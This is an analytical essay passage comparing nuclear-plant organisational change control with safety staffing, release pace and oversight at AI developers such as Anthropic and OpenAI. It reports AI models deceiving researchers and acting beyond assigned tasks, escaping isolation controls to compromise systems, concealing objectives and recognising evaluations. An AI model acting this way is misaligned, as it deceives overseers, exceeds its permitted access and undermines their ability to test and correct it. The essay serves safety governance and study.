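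Ontario Hydro was a publicly owned monopoly with the largest group of reactors in Canada. Deep in debt, it cut its workforce heavily in the early 1990s. In 1997 a team of outside specialists it had brought in judged its nuclear operations to be minimally acceptable, and blamed weak leadership, unclear accountability, low standards and poor training. The company decided to take seven of its nineteen working reactors out of service, partly to concentrate its skilled staff on the other twelve. Ontario's electricity market opened five years later. Some of the improvement that Benson found in Canada may be a recovery from this low point.

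In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. FirstEnergy, the owner, traced the failure to managers who had put production first and done the minimum the rules required. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the company postpone an inspection, largely to spare it the cost of an early shutdown. Ohio had opened its retail market in 2001, but the leak had begun years earlier. The plant still belonged to FirstEnergy's utility subsidiaries, so a comparison of sold and unsold reactors would probably have counted it as unsold.

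On 30 September 1999, three workers at JCO, a fuel processing company in Tokaimura, Japan, poured far too much enriched uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction. Two of them later died. Tait and Whitehead summarize the root causes as poor regulatory oversight, poor safety culture, and inadequate training and qualification. They also describe a reorganization a year earlier, when electricity deregulation had put JCO under severe commercial pressure, that gave the small crew more work and introduced night shifts. The crew then lost its most experienced member to a health problem, and those who remained were inexperienced and wanted to finish quickly. But JCO had been using an unapproved shortcut, with steel buckets, for several years before the accident, so the reorganization cannot have introduced the unsafe method.

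The table separates three possible causes that are easy to confuse.

| Case | Cost pressure | Reorganization or staff cuts | Market competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone, 1996 | Yes | Cost-cutting, but investigators mainly blamed the handling of known problems | Expected, not yet in force |
| Ontario Hydro, 1997 | Yes, from debt | Large staff cuts a few years earlier | None |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Yes, to keep the plant running | Not a main finding | Began after the leak |
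| Tokaimura, 1999 | Yes | More work and night shifts for an inexperienced crew | Indirect, through JCO's customers |

Cost pressure was present in all four cases, but competition in the owner's own electricity market cannot explain the first two and contributed to the third only late, if at all. A monopoly can also cut too far if it has large debts or expects to lose its monopoly. Staff cuts therefore still need review at plants under regulated rates or public ownership.

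The cases are a biased sample, because people investigate plants where something has gone wrong. Many companies cut costs in the same decade without a comparable failure, and nobody wrote a root-cause report about them. Investigators also know the outcome when they begin, which makes an earlier staff cut look more important than it may have seemed at the time.

A procedure for organizational change would probably not have prevented all four failures. With one, a reviewer at JCO might have asked who could train the crew, or what would happen if its most experienced member left. Ontario Hydro might have noticed earlier that it had too few skilled people for nineteen reactors. But managers at Davis-Besse had signs of the leak and did not act on them, and Millstone had a similar problem. Failures like these don't require a reorganization, and change control deals only with the ones that do.

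### British Energy after the audit

British Energy's later history shows what happens when electricity prices fall too low for upkeep to be profitable. Wholesale prices in England and Wales fell by about 40 percent between 1998 and 2002. Gas-fired stations could save fuel by running less, but most of British Energy's costs were fixed. In September 2002 it asked the government for help to avoid insolvency. The government lent it £410 million, soon raised the limit to £650 million, and took on much of the future cost of managing its spent fuel and dismantling its stations. The company's lenders accepted shares in place of what they were owed. The restructuring ended in January 2005 and left the original shareholders with only a few percent of the company.

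Breakdowns repeatedly reduced British Energy's output in these years. The company acknowledged that it had invested too little in its stations, and began a long programme of repairs, training and better maintenance. An owner short of money still wants to run its reactors, because each unit of electricity sells for more than the fuel costs. Greater reliability would also raise its profits, but it may not be able to fund even a repair that would pay for itself within two years.

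British Energy's plants could be in poor condition without being unsafe. Inspectors could still keep a reactor shut until its owner had made the repairs, and the worst consequences of the company's troubles were financial. It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the market. The gas-cooled reactors were ageing, and some of their parts were difficult to inspect or replace. The staff cuts of the 1990s may have made matters worse, but prices collapsed so soon afterwards that nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Even so, the savings from job cuts did not make the company financially secure. It had promised savings of £50 million a year, but just over six years after privatization it needed a £650 million loan.

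### Whether change control has made plants safer

Regulators and companies have used formal procedures for organizational change for more than twenty years. A convincing test of these procedures would compare safety at organizations that used them with safety at similar ones that did not. The two main European research projects conducted while regulators were adopting them did not make this comparison, and neither did the economic studies of American reactors.

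The first project ran from August 1998 to the end of 1999 and brought together regulators, researchers and a utility from seven countries, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The Technical Research Centre of Finland (VTT) coordinated the work and produced the final report, *Organisational Factors*. At a seminar in Madrid, 68 participants discussed how to judge an organizational change in advance. They concluded that no method could guarantee that a change was adequate, although a company still had to justify the change. VTT described the project's conclusions as the shared view of the partners, who had made no specific effort to validate them.

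The project also found that reviews of organizations seldom gave comparable results, and that the results often seemed to depend more on the reviewers than on the organization. If one team rates a company as good in 2000 and another rates it as poor in 2005, the company may have declined or the second team may have been stricter. Testing whether change control works therefore requires a way of measuring organizations that gives the same result whoever uses it.

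The European Union also funded the second project, LearnSafe, whose first phase studied the management of change. Björn Wahlström of the Finnish centre summed up its advice in *Evaluation and Assessment Criteria for Management of Change* (2004). He recommended starting early, involving the people affected, and interviewing key staff afterwards while the change was still fresh in their minds. Drawing on experience in several countries, he judged that a careful process should avoid the pitfalls, but LearnSafe did not report how safety had developed at plants with and without one.

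Wahlström reported that some regulators had begun to require notice of major reorganizations, and that regulators and companies sometimes struggled to agree on what a notice should contain and how the regulator should review it. He also suggested that a company might have to relocate people who opposed almost any change. Like the IAEA's advice on overcoming resistance, this suggestion risks silencing staff whose objections are sound.

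Britain's Condition 36 does not provide a natural experiment either, because it took effect at every licensed site at once and left no British comparison group. British Energy's finances collapsed two and a half years later, which would obscure any modest effect on its stations. A comparison with the United States would have to allow for differences in reactors, owners and inspection style.

Comparing individual reorganizations would give a larger sample than comparing countries. Suppose that 10 percent of reorganizations without change control lead to a measurable loss of capability, and that the procedure cuts this to 5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about

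7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431 reorganizations in each group

That is a large number for an industry with few companies. Companies also apply the strictest review to the riskiest changes, so a simple comparison could make strict review look harmful.

The direct evidence is therefore about whether the procedure finds problems, which is easier to establish than whether it prevents accidents. The 2003 fuel-cleaning incident at the Paks plant in Hungary followed a change that a reviewer could have questioned. According to Tait and Whitehead, the plant had contracted out the operation of a cleaning system in 2000, and by 2003 the job had become much more extensive. The plant's own reactor staff had not developed, reviewed or approved the cleaning procedures. Thirty fuel assemblies overheated in the cleaning tank and were seriously damaged. A review of the larger contract might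 have led someone to check the cooling, but a reviewer who looked only at staffing and responsibilities might have missed the problem.

British Energy had a written procedure for staff cuts from 1996, but its managers still released people whose skills it needed. A study that recorded only whether a company had a procedure would have counted British Energy as protected. Researchers could learn more by using the registers of changes that British companies already keep to check whether managers completed the enablers (the steps required before a change) before people left, and whether the remaining team could still do the work two years later. This would show whether companies that follow the procedure keep more of the expertise it is meant to protect, though not how many accidents it has prevented.

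## Commercial pressure on AI developers compared with pressure on nuclear operators

Nuclear regulators developed change control for companies that were cutting staff while running the same reactors for decades. The companies that develop the most capable AI models are mostly growing. They hire, spend heavily on computing power and often release a new model within weeks or months of the last one. Their safety staff test whether a model follows instructions and whether it could help someone carry out a serious attack. They also build safeguards and monitor models in use. This work can grow faster than the number of people doing it, even if nobody loses a job.

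### Where the money goes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The table gives its results in billions of dollars, as Nolan reported them in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
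| Operating profit or loss | 0.97 profit | 0.57 loss |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term deals, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Cutting safety staff would do little for accounts like these. Suppose that a developer of this size employs 500 safety staff at $1 million each a year. Both numbers are invented. Their share of its operating expenses would be

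$0.5 billion ÷ (4 × $17.5 billion) ≈ 0.7 percent

At an American nuclear plant in the 1990s, labour was about half the running cost.

Time is worth far more to an AI developer. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, or about 13.7 percent a month if the growth was steady. If all of that growth came from new models, releasing every model a month later would have reduced the quarter's revenue by

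$17 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.137) ≈ $2 billion

This is a high estimate, because older models also win new customers. But even a quarter of it would pay the hypothetical safety team for a year. A manager under commercial pressure therefore has little reason to dismiss safety staff and a strong reason to give them less time. Nuclear owners had a similar motive to shorten maintenance shutdowns, but waiting cost them money more immediately, since an idle reactor earns nothing. A developer that delays a release can keep selling its previous model, and loses most if a competitor releases a better one in the meantime.

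Anthropic may come to resemble a nuclear operator more closely. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Contract discounts and lower prices on new models also reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Fixed costs and falling prices ruined British Energy's finances in 2002, and a developer whose growth stalled could face the same combination.

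Anthropic is far from that point. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's close reading of the filing, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. If Anthropic's safety teams are short of people, lack of money is not the reason. Other developers may be under more financial strain.

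### Anthropic's duties and its warnings to investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of stockholder votes on other matters.

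This structure leaves directors freer than British Energy's were to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it does not oblige them to keep a particular number of safety staff or to assess a reorganization before carrying it out. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which he thought looked like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the shares less because of the company's legal form.

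Anthropic's SEC filing devotes about 90 pages to risks. The company wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warned that its models had become better at defeating some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. As a result, its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

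A company can be sued for misleading investors, so its lawyers have reason to list every serious risk, including unlikely ones. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, points out that this liability also makes the warnings more credible than a blog post. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. The warnings show which weaknesses managers knew about, but phrases like "may decline" don't measure any decline, and the warnings don't estimate how many people the safety work needs.

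### More safety staff, less time per release

A developer's safety capacity per model can shrink even as its safety team grows. For example, a hypothetical developer might have 60 safety staff and release four models in its first year, then have 120 and release twelve two years later. Its safety staff per model would fall from 15 to 10.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 60 | 120 |
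| Releases | 4 | 12 |
| Person-months available per release | 60 × 12 ÷ 4 = 180 | 120 × 12 ÷ 12 = 120 |

If checking a model takes 150 person-months, the team had 30 person-months to spare on each release in the first year and is 30 short in the third, even though the company can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety staff.

The shortage is worse if many of them are new. Suppose that 60 of the 120 have just joined, that each does half as much as an experienced colleague, and that each takes up a tenth of a colleague's time. The team then does the work of

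60 × 0.5 + 60 − 60 × 0.1 = 84 people

With monthly releases, that leaves 84 person-months for each, less than half the original figure. British Energy's engineers similarly lost time to supervising contractors, but the cause there was staff cuts.

Counting releases can also exaggerate the problem. If eight of the twelve models are smaller versions that reuse earlier tests and need only 30 person-months each, the year's work comes to

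4 × 150 + 8 × 30 = 840 person-months

The team has 84 × 12 = 1,008, so it can cope. An outsider who knows how many staff and releases there are still needs to know how much checking each release requires.

Releases came quickly in 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and the models Sol and Luna later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Checking was also increasing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards than earlier models.

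### Releases that OpenAI delayed

OpenAI told the public in August that safety work was affecting its pace. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: early evidence about Astra's abilities, and an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Gangwar summarized press reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

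The delay is good evidence that a safety test can stop a commercially valuable product in the middle of a race. It was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI acknowledged that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders cannot check by how much, because they do not know what schedule the company would otherwise have kept.

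The decision is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI has enough safety staff, because a model can fail only the tests that somebody has time to design and run. If a reorganization broke up the team that wrote the deception tests, fewer models might fail, and the company would look safer to outsiders.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes their replacement, a set of "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" in which Anthropic publishes goals and grades its own progress.

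The policy change is documented. The essay's explanation, that Anthropic gave up the promise as keeping it became more expensive, is an inference from the timing and the rise in the company's value since 2023. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic holds that slowing down is useful only if the whole industry does it, though the company will let outside evaluators work on its premises. OpenAI takes a similar view in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

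A developer that paused alone could lose its customers, and with them its influence over how the industry behaves, while less careful competitors carried on. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them slows down.

The change also weakens safety staff's claim on people and time within the company. Under a firm commitment to pause, that claim was strong because unfinished safety work could in principle hold up the whole development programme. Now, unfinished work may mean only that the company misses a goal it set for itself and gives itself a poor grade. Nuclear Electric's managers made a comparable change when they loosened their rule on trained replacements, although Anthropic made its change in public.

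### What departing employees can show

Outsiders know much less about safety staffing than about spending. Developers do not routinely publish how many people work on safety, how many have left or which skills only one person has. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it was changing its safety teams and dissolving some of them, but outsiders cannot tell from a team's dissolution whether its work continued elsewhere.

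Former employees provide some of the missing evidence. Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI reports that he later told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His judgement about competition is an interpretation of what he saw, but it is plausible because British inspectors found much the same at British Energy. The inspectors, however, could interview staff in confidence and check the answers against company documents.

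Without that kind of access, nobody can tell from a few public departures whether a developer has lost safety capability. People who resign quietly may have had more important skills than those who leave publicly, and someone who criticizes a former employer may have seen only part of the company.

### Licences and liability

AI developers in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, need no operating licence to train or release a model, unlike nuclear operators. This makes reorganizations more dangerous, because a developer can merge its testing and product teams without telling anyone outside the company, and outsiders have no agreed description of the old organization to compare with the new one. The one advantage is that a company can correct a bad reporting line the same day it discovers it.

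Some outsiders could now notice such changes. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists discussions with employees among the arrangements. OpenAI set this up voluntarily, so it is less permanent than a licence condition.

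Nuclear law in many countries makes the operator pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, requires it to hold insurance or similar cover, and caps its liability. AI developers have no equivalent regime, and people harmed by a model may have to prove in an ordinary lawsuit that the company was at fault. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

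The lack of such a regime probably makes organizational change somewhat more dangerous, since an insurer with a large sum at stake has a reason to ask who will do the safety work after a reorganization. But the difference is smaller than it first appears, because limits on nuclear liability also protect owners from the full cost of an accident, and a developer with over $100 billion in cash and investments could lose a lot in court.

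### Mobile staff and short-lived products

British Energy struggled to replace its specialists because few people had nuclear experience. AI specialists can often move to a competitor or start a company without changing fields. If two people understand a monitoring system and each decides independently whether to leave, the developer could lose both.

| Chance that each leaves within a year | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing both |
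|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 44% | 6% |

Tripling the resignation rate makes it about ten times as likely that the company will lose everyone who understands the system. A reorganization raises the risk further, because people who dislike the plan can leave before it is finished. Mobility also lets a developer recruit someone who has done similar work elsewhere, and it puts safety staff in a better position to object to a bad decision, because they could easily find another job. On balance, mobility makes organizational change more dangerous, mainly because so many of the losses are unplanned.

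Losing specialist knowledge may do less lasting harm at an AI company than at a nuclear plant, because AI models are replaced much sooner than reactors. A reactor's safety case may rest on calculations from thirty years ago, and losing the last person who understands them can cause trouble for decades. Much of what an AI specialist knows about a particular model is out of date within a year or two. Mistakes may also come to light sooner in AI, because millions of people start using a new model at once, so a company may learn within months that a reorganization has gone wrong.

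The dangerous part of a reorganization is the transition, when new staff are still learning their jobs. If a new employee needs six months to learn the monitoring system and the company releases a model every month, it will release six models before that person is fully competent. A nuclear company can usually keep running the same plant while a successor learns. An AI developer could get the same protection by slowing its releases during a reorganization, but it would lose time.

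### AI systems that do part of the work

The largest difference, which has no close parallel in nuclear power, is that AI developers can hand their own work to their products. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Commercial pressure encourages companies to hand over more of this work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

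Using AI tools to check releases can make a reorganization safer, because the tools remain available if staff resign and can repeat the same test under a new manager. If they halved the human work of checking a release, the hypothetical developer would need 75 person-months instead of 150, which is within the 84 that its team can supply.

That calculation assumes the tools are right, and it leaves out a loss of independence. If two people each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If the same model does both checks and misses the same one in ten each time, one fault in ten gets through. An organization chart would not show this added risk if another copy of the model replaced the second reviewer.

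Unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, an AI model can also interfere with its own testing. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of its research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The engineers who build and monitor such controls therefore matter even when a model could do most of their routine work.

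Handing work to AI probably makes organizational change more dangerous overall, because a developer can lose expertise without losing any staff. Engineers who only read a model's reports may gradually lose the ability to tell when the model is wrong. The British inspectors feared the same would happen to nuclear staff who only read contractors' reports. A new model version can also change overnight how hundreds of tasks are done, even though every employee keeps the same job title and manager.

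## Which parts of nuclear change control suit an AI developer

An AI developer could adopt most of the nuclear procedure without waiting for a law. It could list the skills its safety work needs and make people finish a handover before they move, about as easily as a nuclear company can. It would have to adapt the procedures for grading changes, counting small changes and watching indicators, because AI safety work changes faster and has fewer settled methods. The clearest gap is that AI developers have no outsider with the power to halt a change. These judgements are based on comparison with nuclear power, not on results from AI companies.

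### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear safety

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys research that draws on nuclear regulation. Researchers working on domestic safety rules have borrowed risk thresholds, liability law, incident reporting and "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to demonstrate that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. The survey finds these researchers quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. Their ideas mostly concern the model and its risks, and do not address what happens when the people who do the safety work move.

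Safety cases are the most developed of these borrowings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them both for companies regulating themselves and for governments. *International AI Safety Report 2025* described adoption as inconsistent, citing studies which found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. A company that doesn't update its safety case after an incident is unlikely to do so after transferring staff.

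*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates that link each claim to live measurements and governance records. If those records also named the people able to support each claim, transferring one of them could automatically mark the claim for review. This small addition would combine the two halves of the nuclear approach.

Some researchers doubt that safety cases will transfer well. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), on the use of AI in the nuclear industry, notes that a nuclear safety case classifies a plant's components by their relevance to safety and analyses a given design. It found only a few attempts to do this for AI in industries like this, and they were narrow and used hypothetical systems. More broadly, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that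 companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify.

Both criticisms count heavily against any precise estimate of an AI model's risk, but less against change control, which depends on narrower questions. For example, a company can find out in an afternoon whether two people can still run a certain test.

### Listing the skills that safety work needs

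Nuclear companies could write a baseline because they ran the same reactors for decades and their safety cases showed which analyses they needed. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its misalignment argument as eight numbered claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, calls this the most formalized of the report's three arguments about catastrophic risk. A manager could list, for each claim, the tasks that support it and the people who can do them. The list would show where the company depends on a single expert.

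An AI developer's baseline would also go out of date quickly, because each new model can require new tests. The developer should therefore organize it by task and update it with every major release.

The baseline also has to include work that AI systems do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of the concerns listed by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, is that its model Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. That figure is for development in general, not safety work in particular. But where a model does a safety task, a list of employees would be misleading unless it also showed who checks the model and whether that person could do the task alone.

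### Grading when nobody can calculate the harm

An assessor at a nuclear company can consult the safety case to see what depends on a function. An AI developer has less information to work from. Cotra wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the tests. If an evaluator who tests for deception leaves, nobody can work out how much more likely the company is to miss a deceptive model.

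Fixed rules would work better here, like the Slovak utility's rule that no job cut can be given the lowest grade. A developer could give its top grade to any change that leaves a safety task with fewer than two qualified people, moves more than a quarter of a team whose results can delay a release, or puts such a team under the manager responsible for the release. These rules would give some harmless changes the top grade, and a few managers would learn to keep their changes just under the limits. But anyone could check whether a change meets the rules, and its grade would not depend on how dangerous the proposer thinks it is.

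How dangerous a mistake could be also depends on the model. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training were working. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

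If they are right, a badly planned reorganization does less harm now than it will later. Suppose that it doubles the chance that a capable model would misbehave and get past the safeguards, from 1 to 2 percent. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the added risk is

0.01 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.0001

If the chance that it is capable rises to 50 percent, the same reorganization adds

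0.50 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.005

The same change to the company's staff adds fifty times as much risk. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should not reuse last year's grade.

Limited capabilities are a poor reason to neglect change control today, though. The company knows its models are limited because people test them, so a cut to the team that measures capabilities should already get the top grade. The safety margin may also be thin. METR had much better access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In its main finding, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A reorganization can take months, so a developer should grade it for the models expected by the end.

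### Finishing enablers before people move

Nuclear operators and AI developers can usually wait for an enabler, because the existing plant or model keeps earning money. An AI developer also has an advantage over British Energy, whose specialists were leaving the company. Someone who moves from evaluation to product work is still an employee, so a manager can delay the transfer or call the person back.

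Anthropic has shown that it can tolerate some delay. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If Anthropic can delay a model for six weeks, it can also delay a transfer of staff for three.

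AI developers have no inspectors to check that managers completed the enablers, and they value flexibility highly. Calvin also criticized Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and for adopting a second safety framework with no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. That argument is reasonable for general policy in a young field but bad for enablers, which are useful only if a busy manager cannot reinterpret them. A developer could let managers change an enabler, but only in writing and with the agreement of whoever approved the original.

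### Counting small changes

Suppose that a developer moves 5 percent of its evaluators to other work each month and does not replace them. No single move looks serious, and the rule about a quarter of a team would never apply. After a year the team has lost

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

A nuclear company can catch this with a register of changes, because it reorganizes rarely enough for a committee to read every entry. AI developers' teams change too often for that, and a new model version can alter how people work without anyone proposing a change.

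*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) argues that change management that treats changes as separate events is inadequate for software teams that rely on AI agents. It proposes automatically detecting silent changes, such as a supplier updating its model. Each area of risk would have an owner, a trigger for action and someone with the authority to contain the problem. The paper supports this design with its own scoring model, which does not show how the design would work in a company.

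This kind of detection suits changes to tools. For changes to staff, it is easier to compare the safety teams with what they were on a fixed earlier date. Anthropic has proposed that the law require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Each report could give the number of people qualified for each safety task now, six months ago and two years ago.

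Outsiders already track changes to developers' written rules. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in safety frameworks by comparing successive versions with the developer's own account of the changes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. But tracking documents would not reveal that an evaluation team had shrunk by half if the framework's text stayed the same.

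### Judging work done by models and outside evaluators

In nuclear power, the law made the licensee liable for safety, and the licensee's engineers had usually done the work that contractors were taking over. AI developers also start with plenty of expertise, since the people who build a model tend to understand it better than outsiders do. But developers are more likely to lose that expertise by handing tasks to models than by hiring contractors.

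The British inspectors' test of whether a team could still do its contractor's work also suits a team that relies on AI tools, and an AI developer can run it more easily than a nuclear company can. Once a quarter, the developer could switch off the AI tools for one evaluation, have people do the work by hand, and compare their results with the tools' results. If nobody knows how to begin, the company is no longer an intelligent customer. People may also find failures that the tools missed, which would teach the company about its tools as well as its staff.

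An AI developer that uses outside auditors still needs its own experts to answer the auditors' questions and to notice when the auditors are wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors review a company's internal analyses and safety cases as well as its raw test results, and judge whether the company has a culture of looking for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident.

### Early indicators

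Nuclear indicators are useful because a plant does similar work year after year, so a growing maintenance backlog is informative. AI developers collect far more data, but their test results are hard to compare over time. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its misalignment argument, that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. A new model may fail fewer tests because it behaves better, because it recognized the tests, or because the company lost the people who designed the hard ones.

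Measuring the evaluation work itself is safer. A developer could track how many planned tests the team finishes before a release, how often a person rechecks an AI tool's verdict, and how long results remain unexplained. Frequent releases help because each one provides a new measurement.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) explains why a company should not wait for incidents. In several first-hand accounts, researchers who left leading developers between 2024 and 2026 described standards that eroded over a series of releases where nothing visibly went wrong. The paper describes its contribution as conceptual and states that historical cases from other industries do not establish that this is happening in AI companies. INSAG's first two stages of decline look much the same, so the pattern is at least worth watching for.

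### Half the evaluation team moves before a launch

A hypothetical developer plans to launch a model in ten weeks and has 20 evaluators. The head of product asks for ten of them to help prepare the launch and promises to return them afterwards. The baseline lists the tasks the team has to cover.

| Task | Qualified now | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 8 | 4 |
| Alignment tests | 6 | 3 |
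| Attempts to break the safeguards | 5 | 2 |
| Tests of the monitoring system | 3 | 1 |
| Checks on the AI grader, a model that marks test results | 2 | 0 |

The first column adds up to 24 because four evaluators can each do two tasks. All four are on the head of product's list, since people who can do both are useful in product too. The team would therefore lose half its people but more than half its qualifications (14 of 24).

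The baseline entry also covers workload. The evaluation takes 150 person-weeks, and each person is available for 8.5 of the ten weeks (85 percent).

20 × 8.5 = 170 person-weeks before the move

10 × 8.5 = 85 person-weeks after it

The head of product proposes grading the move as minor because it is temporary. The grade depends on the harm a badly planned move could do, so the assessor ignores the promise to return people, which is a precaution. With a badly planned move, the company might release a model without discovering that it can help someone carry out a serious attack. The move would also leave two tasks with fewer than two qualified people each. It gets the top grade, and the decision goes to a safety committee of the board.

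**Enablers.** The committee sets three conditions.

- New AI tools must reduce the human work to an amount that the remaining evaluators can finish in time.
- Two people who are staying must each re-mark 150 of the AI grader's results without help, and the departing experts must agree with their verdicts.
- A second person who is staying must run a complete test of the monitoring system alone.

The number 150 gives a good chance of finding a faulty grader. If the grader is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the chance that a random sample contains at least one error is

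1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The developer tries the new tools and finds that they save 30 percent of the human work, leaving 105 person-weeks. Ten evaluators still could not finish that in time, but fifteen could, since they would provide 15 × 8.5 = 127.5 person-weeks. Five people may therefore move once the other two enablers are complete, and the other five stay until after the launch.

As a countermeasure, the head of product agrees in writing to return any of the five within two working days if the head of evaluation asks. If that is not enough, the company postpones the launch or first releases the model to a small group of testers.

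**Indicators.** Each week the head of evaluation reports three indicators. Action is required if less than 90 percent of planned tests were finished on time, the team's extra hours are above 10 percent, or more than three results have gone unexplained for over a week.

The safety committee writes down the conditions for a halt before anyone moves, while nobody yet knows which test will be late. The company will not release the model while any planned test for dangerous capabilities is unfinished or any serious result is unexplained. It will stop moving people if an indicator stays at its action level for two weeks. Only the committee can lift either restriction.

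The move also affects the safety case. The table is based on the claims in Anthropic's published argument. It shows which ones a company with a similar argument would probably need to review if all ten people left.

| Claim, in brief | What the move changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Half as many people test capabilities |
| 2. Known misalignment is likely to do little harm | Fewer people investigate known problems |
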